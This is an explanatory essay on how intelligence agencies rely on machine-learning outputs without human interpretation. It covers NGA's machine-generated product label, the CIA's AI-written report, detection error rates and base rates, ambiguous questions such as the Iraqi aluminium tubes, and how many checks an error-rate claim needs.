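# Relying on machine-learning outputs without human interpretation in intelligence analysis and other high-stakes decisions

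## What it means to rely on a machine output as it stands

A machine-learning model is a program that works from patterns in past examples rather than from rules written out by a programmer. Intelligence agencies use such models to find objects in satellite images, to translate and sort what they collect, and, more recently, to draft text. Armed forces, police and public bodies use them to identify targets, suspects and doubtful benefit claims. Usually, a person judges what the output means before anyone acts on it. Two American agencies have now announced products that appear to have been released without this step.

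The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite imagery and other location data for the US government. In June 2025 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said it was putting a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), on some of its products. He said that no human hands had touched these products, and that readers up to the president needed to know that so they could ask further questions. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the label includes a matrix showing which step a machine performed, exploitation (identifying objects and activity in the image) or dissemination (sending the product to its readers). Having a machine send out a product departs much less from usual practice than having it also determine what the image shows. An NGA spokesperson said the agency could not release an image of the template or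 its full wording, and Whitworth gave no figure for how many products carry the label or how often they are wrong.

He did name three jobs in which a person may still need to double-check the model: targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain* records that, at an earlier meeting, he summed up the agency's mission as the same three jobs. Together, the two statements leave few obvious candidates for products that nobody checks, and it is hard to tell from outside what those products are.

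In April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He was speaking at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written "without human involvement", but the phrase is Semafor's, not a quotation from Ellis. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, uses "fully autonomous", while SCSP's own summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, uses "AI-assisted", a term that ordinarily implies a human author. None of the four accounts identifies the report's subject or readers, or states whether an officer checked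 it before it was distributed.

It would also help to know which part of the CIA produced the report. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard the speech, credits the Directorate of Operations, the branch that recruits spies and gathers what they know. One listener's account is weak evidence, but if it is right, the report may have been a write-up of collected material and not an assessment, which is a finished judgement that analysts draw from several sources and write for a decision-maker. Such a write-up puts a source's account into standard form, which is a far narrower job than judging what a foreign government will do next.

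Ellis plans to put AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. They will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards for sound analysis, and flag trends for people to review, Defense One reports. Ellis said the software would not do the analysts' thinking for them. That is a little hard to reconcile with its helping to draft key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an assessment. Whether analysts still do the thinking depends a good deal on how freely they rewrite the draft. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

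### From collection to the decision-maker

In *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them because they cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or walk round an enemy's missile site themselves. The service traditionally gets from observation to interpretation through the intelligence cycle, which *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) divides into collection, processing, analysis and dissemination.

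In the collection stage, a satellite might photograph a missile base. In processing, technicians and software turn the raw signal into a usable image and mark what is in it. An analyst then considers the image alongside an intercepted call and an agent's report, and judges that the unit at the base is preparing to leave its garrison. The written judgement goes to a commander or a minister.

Models are now used at each of these steps, or will be soon. For collection, NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned service that will continuously offer options to the managers who task satellites. For processing, the agency runs NGA Maven, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project and detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. Private suppliers also use models for this work. Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief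 Says* reports that about 85 to 90 percent of the contracts awarded so far under Luno, NGA's programme for buying commercial analysis, use AI in some form. The CIA's AI co-workers belong to the analysis step. NGA's matrix shows that machines already handle some dissemination.

Grunspan and her co-authors, writing in a personal capacity, argue that the intelligence cycle can no longer handle the volume of data. They propose running collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time, rather than just adding models to the old steps. Teams of people and AI systems would exchange findings as they work. They still expect officers to verify outputs and put them in context. The old sequence had a natural point to stop and do this, the analyst's desk, but if everything runs at once, somebody would have to decide where that point is.

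### Four kinds of output, and how they go wrong

Machine-learning outputs come in four common forms. A detection is a claim that a certain kind of object is present in a certain place, such as a launcher at a given set of coordinates. A score is a number assigned to a case, such as 0.83 for the similarity between two faces. A ranking puts cases in order so that an investigator can start at the top, but some case will always rank first, even if none is worth finding. Generated text is prose produced by a language model, which has learned to write from large quantities of text.

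Most detections come from a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. It usually gives each case a score and flags those that reach a cut-off, called the threshold. As an invented example, suppose an agency divides a satellite pass into 1,000 image tiles, 20 of which contain a missile launcher. The base rate, the share of cases that contain the thing sought, is 2 percent. The classifier scores every tile from 0 to 1, and the agency tries two thresholds.

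| Threshold | Launchers flagged, of 20 | Empty tiles flagged, of 980 | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 49 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 14 | 10 | 30% | about 1% |

The miss rate is the share of positive cases that the system fails to flag, here the launchers it misses. The false alarm rate is the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so whoever sets it has judged, before any image arrives, which error is worse.

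At the lower threshold, the system raises 67 flags, and 18 of them are right, a little over one in four. Most of the flags are wrong even though the model errs on only 5 percent of empty tiles, because empty tiles outnumber launchers by 49 to 1.

Another property is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated thing turns out true. If a calibrated model gives 0.7 to a hundred tiles, about seventy of them hold a launcher. The model in the example is poorly calibrated. All 67 tiles it flagged at the lower threshold scored 0.5 or more, so at least half should hold a launcher if the scores were sound probabilities, but only 18 do. Someone who reads "0.5" on the screen as "even odds" would be wrong, and nothing on the screen would show it. The scores may still be useful for ranking tiles, since a model can rank cases well even when its probabilities are inaccurate.

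Generated text fits this scheme poorly. A two-page report contains dozens of claims, some true, some false, and some true but misleading alongside the others. The report has no single threshold to adjust, and people have to agree on what counts as one error before they can state its error rate.

### Reliance, interpretation and explanation

Relying on an output as it stands means acting on it, or passing it on, without a person judging what it means for the question at hand. Passing it on counts because the next reader may assume that someone has already judged it. NGA's label guards against that assumption. The agency relies on an output as it stands when it sends out a fully machine-made product. A commander who reads the label, doubts the picture and asks for another source is judging the output, though later and with less specialist expertise.

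The definition depends on what a person does, not merely on whether one is present. An officer who approves each item with a click, or corrects the spelling, has not judged what it means. A person can also make the final decision based on an output that nobody has examined. This is possible even if, as CIA director John Ratcliffe says in the agency's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), "only people can decide which path to follow".

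Relying on an output as it stands leaves out interpretation, which is a person's judgement of what the output means for the question, given its source, the context and rival explanations. Suppose the classifier correctly detects what looks like a launcher outside its shelter. The crew may be on exercise, the launcher may be out for repair, the unit may be dispersing before an attack, or the object may be a decoy. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* (June 2026), Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said that computer vision helps an analyst know which images to look at, while the analyst's expertise goes into "what it means".

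Interpretation is different from explanation, though people often confuse them. An explanation describes how the model arrived at its output. For the launcher, it might be a map of the pixels that raised the score most. Such a map could be valuable, for instance if it showed that the model had responded to tyre tracks and not to the vehicle, but it would not show whether the crew is on exercise. A person can also interpret a result without an explanation, as when a doctor makes good sense of a blood test without understanding the chemistry of the assay.

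### Lead, evidence, ground for action

How much interpretation an output needs depends heavily on how it is used. The same detection can serve as a lead, as evidence, or as a ground for action. It is a lead when it gives someone reason to look further, as when a collection manager sends another satellite over the site. It is evidence when an analyst weighs it with other information. It is a ground for action when someone treats it as sufficient reason to act, for example by ordering a strike or raising an alert.

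In remarks to the Council on Foreign Relations, Whitworth treated Maven's AI mainly as a source of leads. He said it is useful for target discovery, which means finding candidates. The person with authority to engage then receives a level of confidence that the object is what it seems and not a noncombatant. Whitworth did not know whether targeting would ever become fully autonomous. He thought full autonomy was not the American way of war for offensive operations but probably was for defensive ones. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, he asked for several overlapping sources that agree before a high-confidence identification, so he was treating each detection as evidence.

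A false lead usually wastes only a few minutes of an analyst's time or one satellite pass, while a false ground for action may lead to deaths. Using outputs only as leads is therefore mostly safe for what the model flags, but less safe for what it does not. In the example above, 933 tiles raised no flag at the lower threshold, and two of them hold launchers. If analysts open only the flagged tiles, they rely on the other 933 outputs as they stand, and no one will interpret the two that are wrong. So an agency can truthfully say that a person examines every alert while relying on unreviewed outputs for most of what it collects.

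### Why agencies want it

The reason they give most often is the volume of data. NGA expects that the quantity of geospatial data may triple over five to ten years as new government and commercial satellites come into service. Project Maven began in 2017 because drone video, satellite photographs and intercepted communications were already arriving faster than military intelligence could find people to review them.

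Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that latency, the delay in running images through the models, had improved by 80 percent in a year, and he called speed of this kind the best measure of how a year was going. But a model can get faster without getting more accurate. NGA says on its own page that it is working to improve Maven's models until they meet or exceed human performance at detection, but it publishes no error rates there that would let readers check its progress.

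The argument from unread material seems to me-too versions of the first two until one asks what the model is replacing.

 

This third argument concerns material that no analyst has time to read. A classifier that misses two launchers in twenty still finds eighteen that would otherwise have gone unseen. This is a strong argument for using outputs as leads. It is a much weaker argument for using them as grounds for action, because acting on a false detection could lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle that would not have happened if the image had gone unread.

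Officials tend to argue for adopting AI without making that distinction. Ratcliffe told his audience in June 2026 that the CIA could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology, since none exists. At the SCSP summit, an intelligence officer from the US Indo-Pacific Command argued that not adopting AI is riskier than adopting it. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, was more cautious at the same event, saying that analysts should experiment broadly without exposing policymakers to unrefined outputs. NGA has chosen to release some machine-made products and mark them with its label.

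## Well-defined and ambiguous questions

How safely people can rely on an output without interpreting it depends a good deal on the question it answers. A well-defined question has an agreed set of answers, one of which can be shown to be right. A question is ambiguous when the same data support several answers and no available check settles which is right. Ambiguity depends on the question as well as the data, although people often attribute it to the data alone, as with a blurred photograph or a garbled intercept. Even very clear data can leave a question open, and the same photograph can settle one question while being almost no help with another.

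Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer who recruited and ran agents, notes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that scores of people in every city toss paper cups on the ground every day. Nearly all of them are just littering, but occasionally one is a case officer leaving a dead drop, a hidden item for an agent to collect. He doubts that any surveillance system, with or without AI, could tell the two apart. Good video can show whether a man dropped a cup at ten past two, but not whether he is a spy. Other data could answer that second question. For example, a security service that already suspects the man can pick up the cup.

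### Four tests

Four tests help to show which kind of question an output answers:

1. There is an agreed set of answers.
2. Someone can later find out which answer was true.
3. What the model measures has a stable link to what the question is about.
4. An opponent has little room to shape what the model measures.

Analysts sometimes have to work out what is being asked before they can answer it. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced defence intelligence analysts about a task they remembered well. Four of them described working out the right question as one of their goals. A minister who asks whether a neighbouring country is "getting ready" for war may mean war this month or war at some point, and an analyst can ask which. A classifier chooses among categories that someone fixed before training it, and it will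 often pick one even when none fits.

Nobody can work out an error rate without later checking the answers. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) points out that a general who claims a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses it may have judged badly or just been unlucky. The standard remedy is to check calibration across many forecasts. This is hard in national security because events are rare, officials seldom state their uncertainty explicitly, and, Friedman adds, the most important judgements are often classified. An agency may therefore have thousands of checked aircraft counts but only a handful of checked attack warnings.

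Users need a stable link between what a model measures, such as a pattern of pixels, and what they want to know. Pixel patterns remain a reliable sign of aircraft from year to year because aircraft keep their shape, but the same aircraft may indicate different intentions after a change of government.

To show how an opponent can interfere, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that the software would have to distinguish warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the battle, and that the enemy could change some of those characteristics during it.

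Lindsay also considers eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set for tasks that suit machine learning, and he finds all but one hard to meet in war. Several overlap with the tests above, including well-defined inputs and outputs, a relationship between them that does not change quickly, and clear feedback. None of the eight accounts for an opponent, which is a large omission for intelligence work.

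If a question passes all four tests, someone can check how well a model answers it, but the model may still answer badly.

### One airfield, five questions

Suppose a satellite photographs a military airfield one morning in September, and a model marks 34 aircraft on the apron, the paved area where they park. A commander could ask five questions about that image.

| Question | Agreed answers? | Later check? | Stable link? | Opponent's room |
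|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many aircraft are in view? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Which type are they? | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Some |
| Is the number unusual? | Only once someone picks a comparison | Yes, after that | Yes, after that | More |
| Is this an exercise or preparation for attack? | No, it may be both | Only if an attack comes | Weak | Wide |
| Will the leader order an attack? | Yes, with a date attached | Yes, after the date | Very weak | Wide |

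The aircraft count comes closest to meeting every criterion. Two people can check the image and agree on 34, or find an aircraft the model missed. But if the commander wants to know how many aircraft are at the base, that is a different question, because some may be in hangars. The count could also include decoys.

Identifying an aircraft's type requires a list of types, and people begin to disagree about cases at the edges of that list. Two data scientists noted in a 2021 Defense One article, *What AI Can and Cannot Do for the Intelligence Community*, that a model trained only on airliners cannot classify a MiG-29, a Russian-built fighter. Images also become slightly less reliable evidence of type, since a new variant whose main improvement is its radar may look just like the old one from above. Checking can usually reveal both problems, because a sharper image or a source at the base can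 usually supply the right answer.

Whether 34 aircraft is an unusual number depends on which images it is compared with. Suppose the agency has 60 usable images from the past year, and only two show 34 aircraft or more. The number is rare for the year, but both images date from last September, when the air force held its annual exercise, so it is ordinary for September. The image does not determine which comparison matters, but once a person has chosen one, the question is well-defined and a machine can answer it for every airfield in the country. However, an opponent can exploit that choice by filling the apron every September until the people watching expect it.

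The question of whether this is an exercise or preparation for an attack fails all four tests to some degree. The answers overlap, since an air force can hold a real exercise and then keep its aircraft in place for a real attack. Egypt used manoeuvres to cover its preparations for crossing the Suez Canal in October 1973. The answer can be confirmed later only if the aircraft attack. If they fly home, the exercise may have ended, or the leader may have dropped a plan to attack, perhaps because somebody raised the alarm.

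Even a perfect count of aircraft can be weak evidence that war is coming. *Revenge of the Experts*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, reports that 17 percent of international crises since 1945 reached full-scale war. Suppose an analyst starts from that figure, and that 34 aircraft would appear on this apron in 80 percent of crises heading for war and in 60 percent of the rest (these two percentages are invented). The odds of war start at 17 to 83. Seeing the 34 aircraft multiplies those odds by 80/60, which gives roughly 23 to 83, a probability of 21 percent. The count has raised the analyst's estimate by four percentage points. If the two invented percentages had been equal, it would not have changed the estimate at all.

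Suppose another image shows crews loading live bombs, which happens in 60 percent of crises heading for war and 5 percent of the others. If we start from the same probability as before and consider only this image, the odds of war are multiplied by 12 and the probability rises to about 71 percent. The new data remove much of the ambiguity, even though the question is the same.

Even the starting figure of 17 percent depends on interpretation, because someone has to decide which set of past cases this airfield belongs to. The crises that IGCC describes had already crossed a meaningful threshold, and the data leave out the many provocations that never escalated that far. If there is no serious dispute between the two countries, 17 percent is far too high.

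The question of whether the leader will order an attack does better on two of the tests. If it specifies a date, the possible answers are yes and no, and everyone will know which was right once the date has passed. But the image contains almost nothing a model could measure to answer it. The leader may not have decided yet, and may decide partly in response to what the watchers do. A model could still offer a probability, as language models do in forecasting contests, but it would draw mainly on history and news rather than the image.

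### Neighbouring distinctions

Intelligence officers have long drawn a similar distinction. Joseph Nye, who chaired the US National Intelligence Council in the early 1990s, separated secrets from mysteries in a 1994 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. A secret is something concrete that a spy could steal or a sensor could detect, while a mystery is a question nobody can answer with certainty. Gregory Treverton, who later chaired the same council, preferred the terms "puzzles" and "mysteries". A puzzle has a definite answer that the missing information would supply, whereas the answer to a mystery depends on events and reactions that have not happened yet.

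Nye's distinction between secrets and mysteries concerns whether an answer exists to be found. Whether a question is ambiguous depends on what the available data can settle. If the order to attack is already in a safe, the purpose of the build-up is a secret, but it remains ambiguous to anyone who has only the photograph. Whether it will rain on the airfield tomorrow is a mystery, but the question is well-defined because forecasters have compared their stated probabilities with so many days of weather that a pilot can use the number as it stands. An agency that assigned all secrets to machines and all mysteries to analysts would therefore misassign some questions.

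Ambiguity also differs from random noise and from a lack of knowledge. If a model misses a given aircraft in 10 percent of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in three images in a row is 0.1 percent, so repetition reduces this kind of error. A model that has never been trained on a certain bomber will keep getting it wrong until someone trains it on examples. Neither more images nor more training does much to settle whether the aircraft are there for an exercise or an attack, since a hundred sharper photographs of the same apron would still fit both. Lindsay makes a related point about combat, where the difficulty often goes beyond assigning probabilities to known variables because people do not always know which variables matter. A confidence score covers only the possibilities that the model's designers thought to include.

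Disagreement among labellers, the people who mark up the examples from which a model learns, can be evidence that a question is ambiguous. If three of five labellers call a vehicle a launcher and two call it a fuel truck, the training data will often record only the majority answer, "launcher". A model that matches the majority on 100 such images will score 100 percent, even though two out of five trained people disagree with every one of its answers. The disagreement may instead be caused by vague instructions or a tired labeller. This can be tested by giving labellers better instructions and a better image. If they still disagree, the question is probably ambiguous for data of that kind. Agreement does not prove that a question is well-defined, because five people can share the same mistaken assumption.

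The last related concept is construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a score measures what it is named for. Mulligan cites a model that separated liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, using facial muscle movements, gaze, head position and fleeting expressions. He expects it to do less well in the field. A more basic worry is that the model measures faces, but people will read its score as a measure of deceit. An honest agent may look tense because he fears arrest, and a practised fabricator may look calm.

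A measure can also be well defined without measuring what its name suggests. The New START arms treaty between the United States and Russia counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The resulting count was well defined, but it greatly understated the number of warheads a bomber force could deliver. The negotiators knew this and wrote the rule into the treaty. A "threat score" may rest on a similar convention that nobody has explained to the analyst who uses it.

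### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, and the United States obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. Nobody disputed the measurements. The tubes were 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence.

In their joint assessment of October 2002, the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, the agencies disagreed over what the tubes were for. The CIA and most other agencies believed Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and treated the purchase as important evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Department of Energy, which had the government's leading centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were probably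 not for that programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed and considered artillery rockets a much more likely use.

Both sides argued from the same figures. The alloy was strong enough for a centrifuge rotor, and the tolerances Iraq had asked for looked tighter than a cheap rocket needed. But the walls were about three times as thick as those of the rotor design the CIA had in mind, and the dimensions matched tubes Iraq had already used in an 81-millimetre rocket.

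The question of the tubes' size passes all four tests, since any competent laboratory would have obtained the same numbers. The question of their purpose fails mainly on the link between what people measured and what they wanted to know, because the same tubes could have had either of two uses. Iraq's secrecy did not help analysts decide between them. Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991, so analysts could interpret its concealment as a sign of guilt or simply as habit.

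Other evidence eventually settled what the tubes were for, which more precise measurements of them would not have done. In March 2003, international inspectors who had visited Iraqi sites and studied documents told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything but rockets. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons, also found rockets the best explanation.

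The question seems to have been somewhat less ambiguous than the split suggests. The best-qualified specialists leaned the right way from early on, and a reader who had given their view more weight would have been closer to the right answer. The dispute arose partly from poor handling of expertise, as well as from the evidence. But the Department of Energy's argument was still an interpretation, because it tested rival explanations against the tubes and drew on knowledge of centrifuges that was not in the measurements.

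A machine-learning system would have struggled to represent that dispute. A classifier with two categories, "centrifuge part" and "other", might return "centrifuge part, 0.87". Because rockets would fall under "other", the output would omit the comparison that mattered, between a centrifuge part and a rocket part. War on the Rocks (2026) calls a similar failure in targeting a "triage trap". The system filters out competing hypotheses and presents a single best target, which the commander can only approve. A commander who sees several plausible targets may still pick the wrong one, but can at least compare them.

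### Goldfarb and Lindsay on prediction and judgement

The best-known framework for deciding which military tasks suit machines comes from *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in *International Security* by the economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, the political scientist who wrote about Parnas. They argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper and so raises the value of the good data and clear judgement it depends on, just as cheaper bread expands the market for butter. In a passage that the trade site OODA Loop reprints, they add that organisations will be able to make more predictions, but their performance may not improve in every case.

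Prediction here means using available information to fill in missing information, so it covers recognising an aircraft as well as forecasting a war. Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth. A weather model can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying it.

The usefulness of AI for a task then depends on two dimensions, the data and the difficulty of the judgement. An earlier version of the argument, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sets out four cells under these names:

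| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation risk (targeting error) |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | Human advantage (strategy and command) |

Judgement is "defined" when someone can specify in advance what to do in each case. The 2020 essay compares this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment plan, while diabetes and depression require a doctor who knows the particular patient. The category most relevant to autonomous weapons is automation risk, in which a machine has a clear goal but poor data, so it may carry out its instructions efficiently against the wrong people.

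The framework explains much of the airfield example. Counting aircraft and flagging unusual numbers, once someone has chosen what to compare them with, both belong under automation advantage. Goldfarb and Lindsay place intelligence as a whole under human-machine teaming, partly because data may lose relevance as circumstances change and people have to notice when that happens.

The grid fits ambiguity less neatly, because judgement in the grid's sense concerns values, while interpretation concerns meaning. The purpose of the tubes was a question of fact, while how much risk of an Iraqi bomb the United States should accept was a question of value for elected leaders to decide. Both questions were hard, so someone using the grid could easily classify both as difficult judgement. Keeping them apart matters because a leader's fear of one outcome should affect how strongly he responds to weak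 evidence, but not what he thinks the evidence shows.

*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a National Interest article about Ukraine, goes further. It argues that the most important questions about the war, such as the aims and resolve of its leaders, are "not really about prediction at all" and that only humans can answer them. This is convincing for a leader choosing his own aims, but an analyst in another capital has to infer those aims from evidence, which is prediction by its writers' own definition. The article also concedes that almost everyone overestimated Russia and underestimated Ukraine, even with the best data and assessments available, so human interpreters may be necessary and still be wrong.

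### Whether better models move the line

A sceptic could reply that today's ambiguous questions are just the ones that models have not learned to answer yet. Some evidence supports this. The 2021 Defense One article predicted that machine learning would struggle with planning, dissemination and evaluation, and it invited counter-arguments, "especially any written with GPT-3", an early language model. The NGA now has a label for products that machines disseminate, and the CIA says that AI has generated an intelligence report. In remarks published by Georgia Tech, where he teaches, Lindsay listed the parts of warfare that machines have already taken over and wondered when they would take over judgement, or whether some of it would always be beyond them.

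A better model affects the four tests differently. It does not supply agreement on the answers, which comes from people, or a later check, which comes from events. It can help with the link between data and meaning, because people may call a question ambiguous when they have missed a pattern. Mulligan gives the example of a case officer who has glued a memory card inside a paper cup and may set the cup down gently so that the card does not fall out. He warns that this is unnatural behaviour and that AI can spot it, which can help distinguish a spy from a litterer.

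Suppose a video of a man tossing away a cup looks the same, on average and in every detail, whether he is a litterer or a spy. Anything a program computes from the video will then also come out the same, so the program cannot tell which he is. In the airfield arithmetic, the multiplier is exactly 1, and the odds that he is a spy don't change. A larger model cannot fix this, because its input contains nothing that distinguishes the two cases. It would need other data, such as the man's past movements, and adding those creates a new pairing of data and question.

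Nobody can tell in advance whether a multiplier is exactly 1 or whether a better model could find a faint pattern, so it is worth trying new models even on questions that seem hopeless. But showing that a model has found a real pattern requires testing it on cases with verified answers, and there are very few of these for surprise attacks. Anyone who claims that a new model has made "exercise or attack" a well-defined question would need a record of build-ups, including those that did not lead to an attack, and reliable knowledge of what each government intended.

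An opponent can also make a well-defined question ambiguous again. Mulligan advises case officers to fix the card securely enough that they can toss the cup like any other piece of rubbish. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the same on a larger scale. Once AI becomes good at solving a problem, they argue, a savvy adversary will try to change the problem.

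## From an error rate to a decision to act

When a question is well-defined, someone can check a model's answers and count the wrong ones. The argument for relying on an output as it stands starts from that count. It has three premises:

1. Someone has measured how often outputs of this kind are wrong.
2. The case at hand is of the kind they measured.
3. Acting on the output costs less, in expectation, than waiting for a person to judge it.

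"In expectation" means on average over many such cases, with each possible result weighted by its probability. People accept the same argument when they leave a building because of a smoke alarm, without first working out what the alarm means. Alarms work tolerably well, their kitchen is much like any other, and ten minutes outside is a small inconvenience. The argument fails if any premise is false. The premise that the case at hand resembles the test cases is especially fragile, because conditions can change after the test (distribution shift). The premises about the measured error rate and the consequences of error are largely a matter of arithmetic, although agencies often lack the numbers.

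### How many checks a claim needs

Suppose an agency checks 500 of a model's outputs against the truth and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, since a model that errs once in a thousand cases will often make no mistakes in 500. If the true rate is p and the checks are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would make this chance less than 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 500 checks with no errors, the agency can claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.6 percent.

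This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. They were writing for fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications from keyhole operations.

Claiming an error rate of no more than 0.1 percent requires 2,995 checks with no errors, a figure that also appears in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper about software that reads financial documents. One error raises the requirement to about 4,700 checks, and two raise it to about 6,300. The paper proposes that software should process a document automatically only if the upper bound on the software's error rate is below a limit chosen by the owner of the process. A model with one error in 2,000 checks has an observed rate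 of 0.05 percent, but it would fail a limit of 0.1 percent because its upper bound is about 0.24 percent.

The checks also have to be independent, and it is easy to overcount them. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser-based object detection, defines one unit as whatever the test treats as a single independent draw, which may be a whole recorded sequence. By that standard, 3,000 image tiles from one satellite pass over a desert on a clear morning might amount to only a handful of checks. The requirement also applies to each condition separately, so an agency that wants to claim an error rate of 0.1 percent in snow, haze and desert needs about 3,000 error-free units in each.

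An agency that makes several claims at once needs more checks for each one if it wants to be confident in all of them. If it makes ten claims, each at 95 percent confidence, its confidence that all ten hold may be as low as 50 percent. It can raise that to 95 percent by requiring 99.5 percent confidence for each claim, but then each claim that an error rate is below 0.1 percent needs about 5,300 checks with no errors.

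Published figures often omit the information a reader would need for any of this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) collects zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers, including one from OpenAI for repeated attempts at a single task. According to the paper, a reader can't tell whether a reported 0 percent means no errors occurred unless the developer gives the number of trials and the rounding rule. For example, four errors in 1,000 trials become 0 percent when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

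Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean test, one that finds no errors, should change a reader's mind. She writes about tests for harmful behaviour in AI models, but the calculation is general. Suppose the reader is unsure whether the error rate is 1 percent or 0.5 percent. A run of 520 clean trials cuts the odds of the higher rate to about 7 percent of their earlier value, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the candidate rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same 520 trials cut the odds only to 77 percent of their earlier value. A clean test of modest size can therefore be quite informative about common errors but nearly useless for rare ones.

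Ordinary software can partly avoid this problem. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testing alone would need about three billion runs without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion, and it proposes proving most of a program correct and testing only the remainder. This approach is unlikely to help with a launcher detector, because nobody can formally define what a launcher looks like from above.

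An agency might collect 3,000 verified cases of aircraft counts in a few weeks. For a model that warns of surprise attacks, the same number would take 300 years, assuming that ten serious military build-ups occur around the world each year and that the agency always learns afterwards what each government intended. The miss rate would be even harder to measure, because only actual attacks count towards it. A model that had caught all 20 of 20 past attacks could still have a true miss rate of 14 percent, and those 20 would not count as checks if its designers had used them to build it. The agency could add simulated attacks, but it would then have to show that real attacks resemble them.

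### What a flag is worth

Even when the false alarm rate is well measured, a decision-maker cannot work out from it alone what share of the flagged people are guilty. In the launcher example, most flags were wrong because empty tiles far outnumbered launchers, and the share of wrong flags grows as targets become rarer.

Imagine a detector that searches a population of 10 million for 1,000 true targets. It catches 99 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 990 targets and 9,999 innocent people, and a flag is right 990 times in 10,989, or 9 percent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

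chance that a flag is right = s × b / (s × b + q × (1 − b))

Here, s is the share of targets caught, b is the base rate and q is the false alarm rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same rule to mass surveillance and calls the problem the base-rate trap.

The rule is easier to use with odds, as in the airfield example. Before the detector runs, the odds that a given person is a target are 1 to 9,999. A flag is 990 times as likely for a target as for an innocent person (99 percent divided by 0.1 percent), and this number is the flag's likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two gives odds of 990 to 9,999. With the detector unchanged, only the base rate moves the result:

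| Share of candidates who are real targets | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |

A supplier could truthfully call this detector more than 99 percent accurate in every row. In the population of 10 million, it is 99.9 percent accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.99 percent accurate.

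Test reports often omit the number in the right-hand column. American courts use pretrial risk tools when deciding whom to release before trial. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) finds that the major validation studies of these tools typically report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so the same AUC is compatible with every row of the table. The studies rarely report how often a flag is right at the threshold the courts use.

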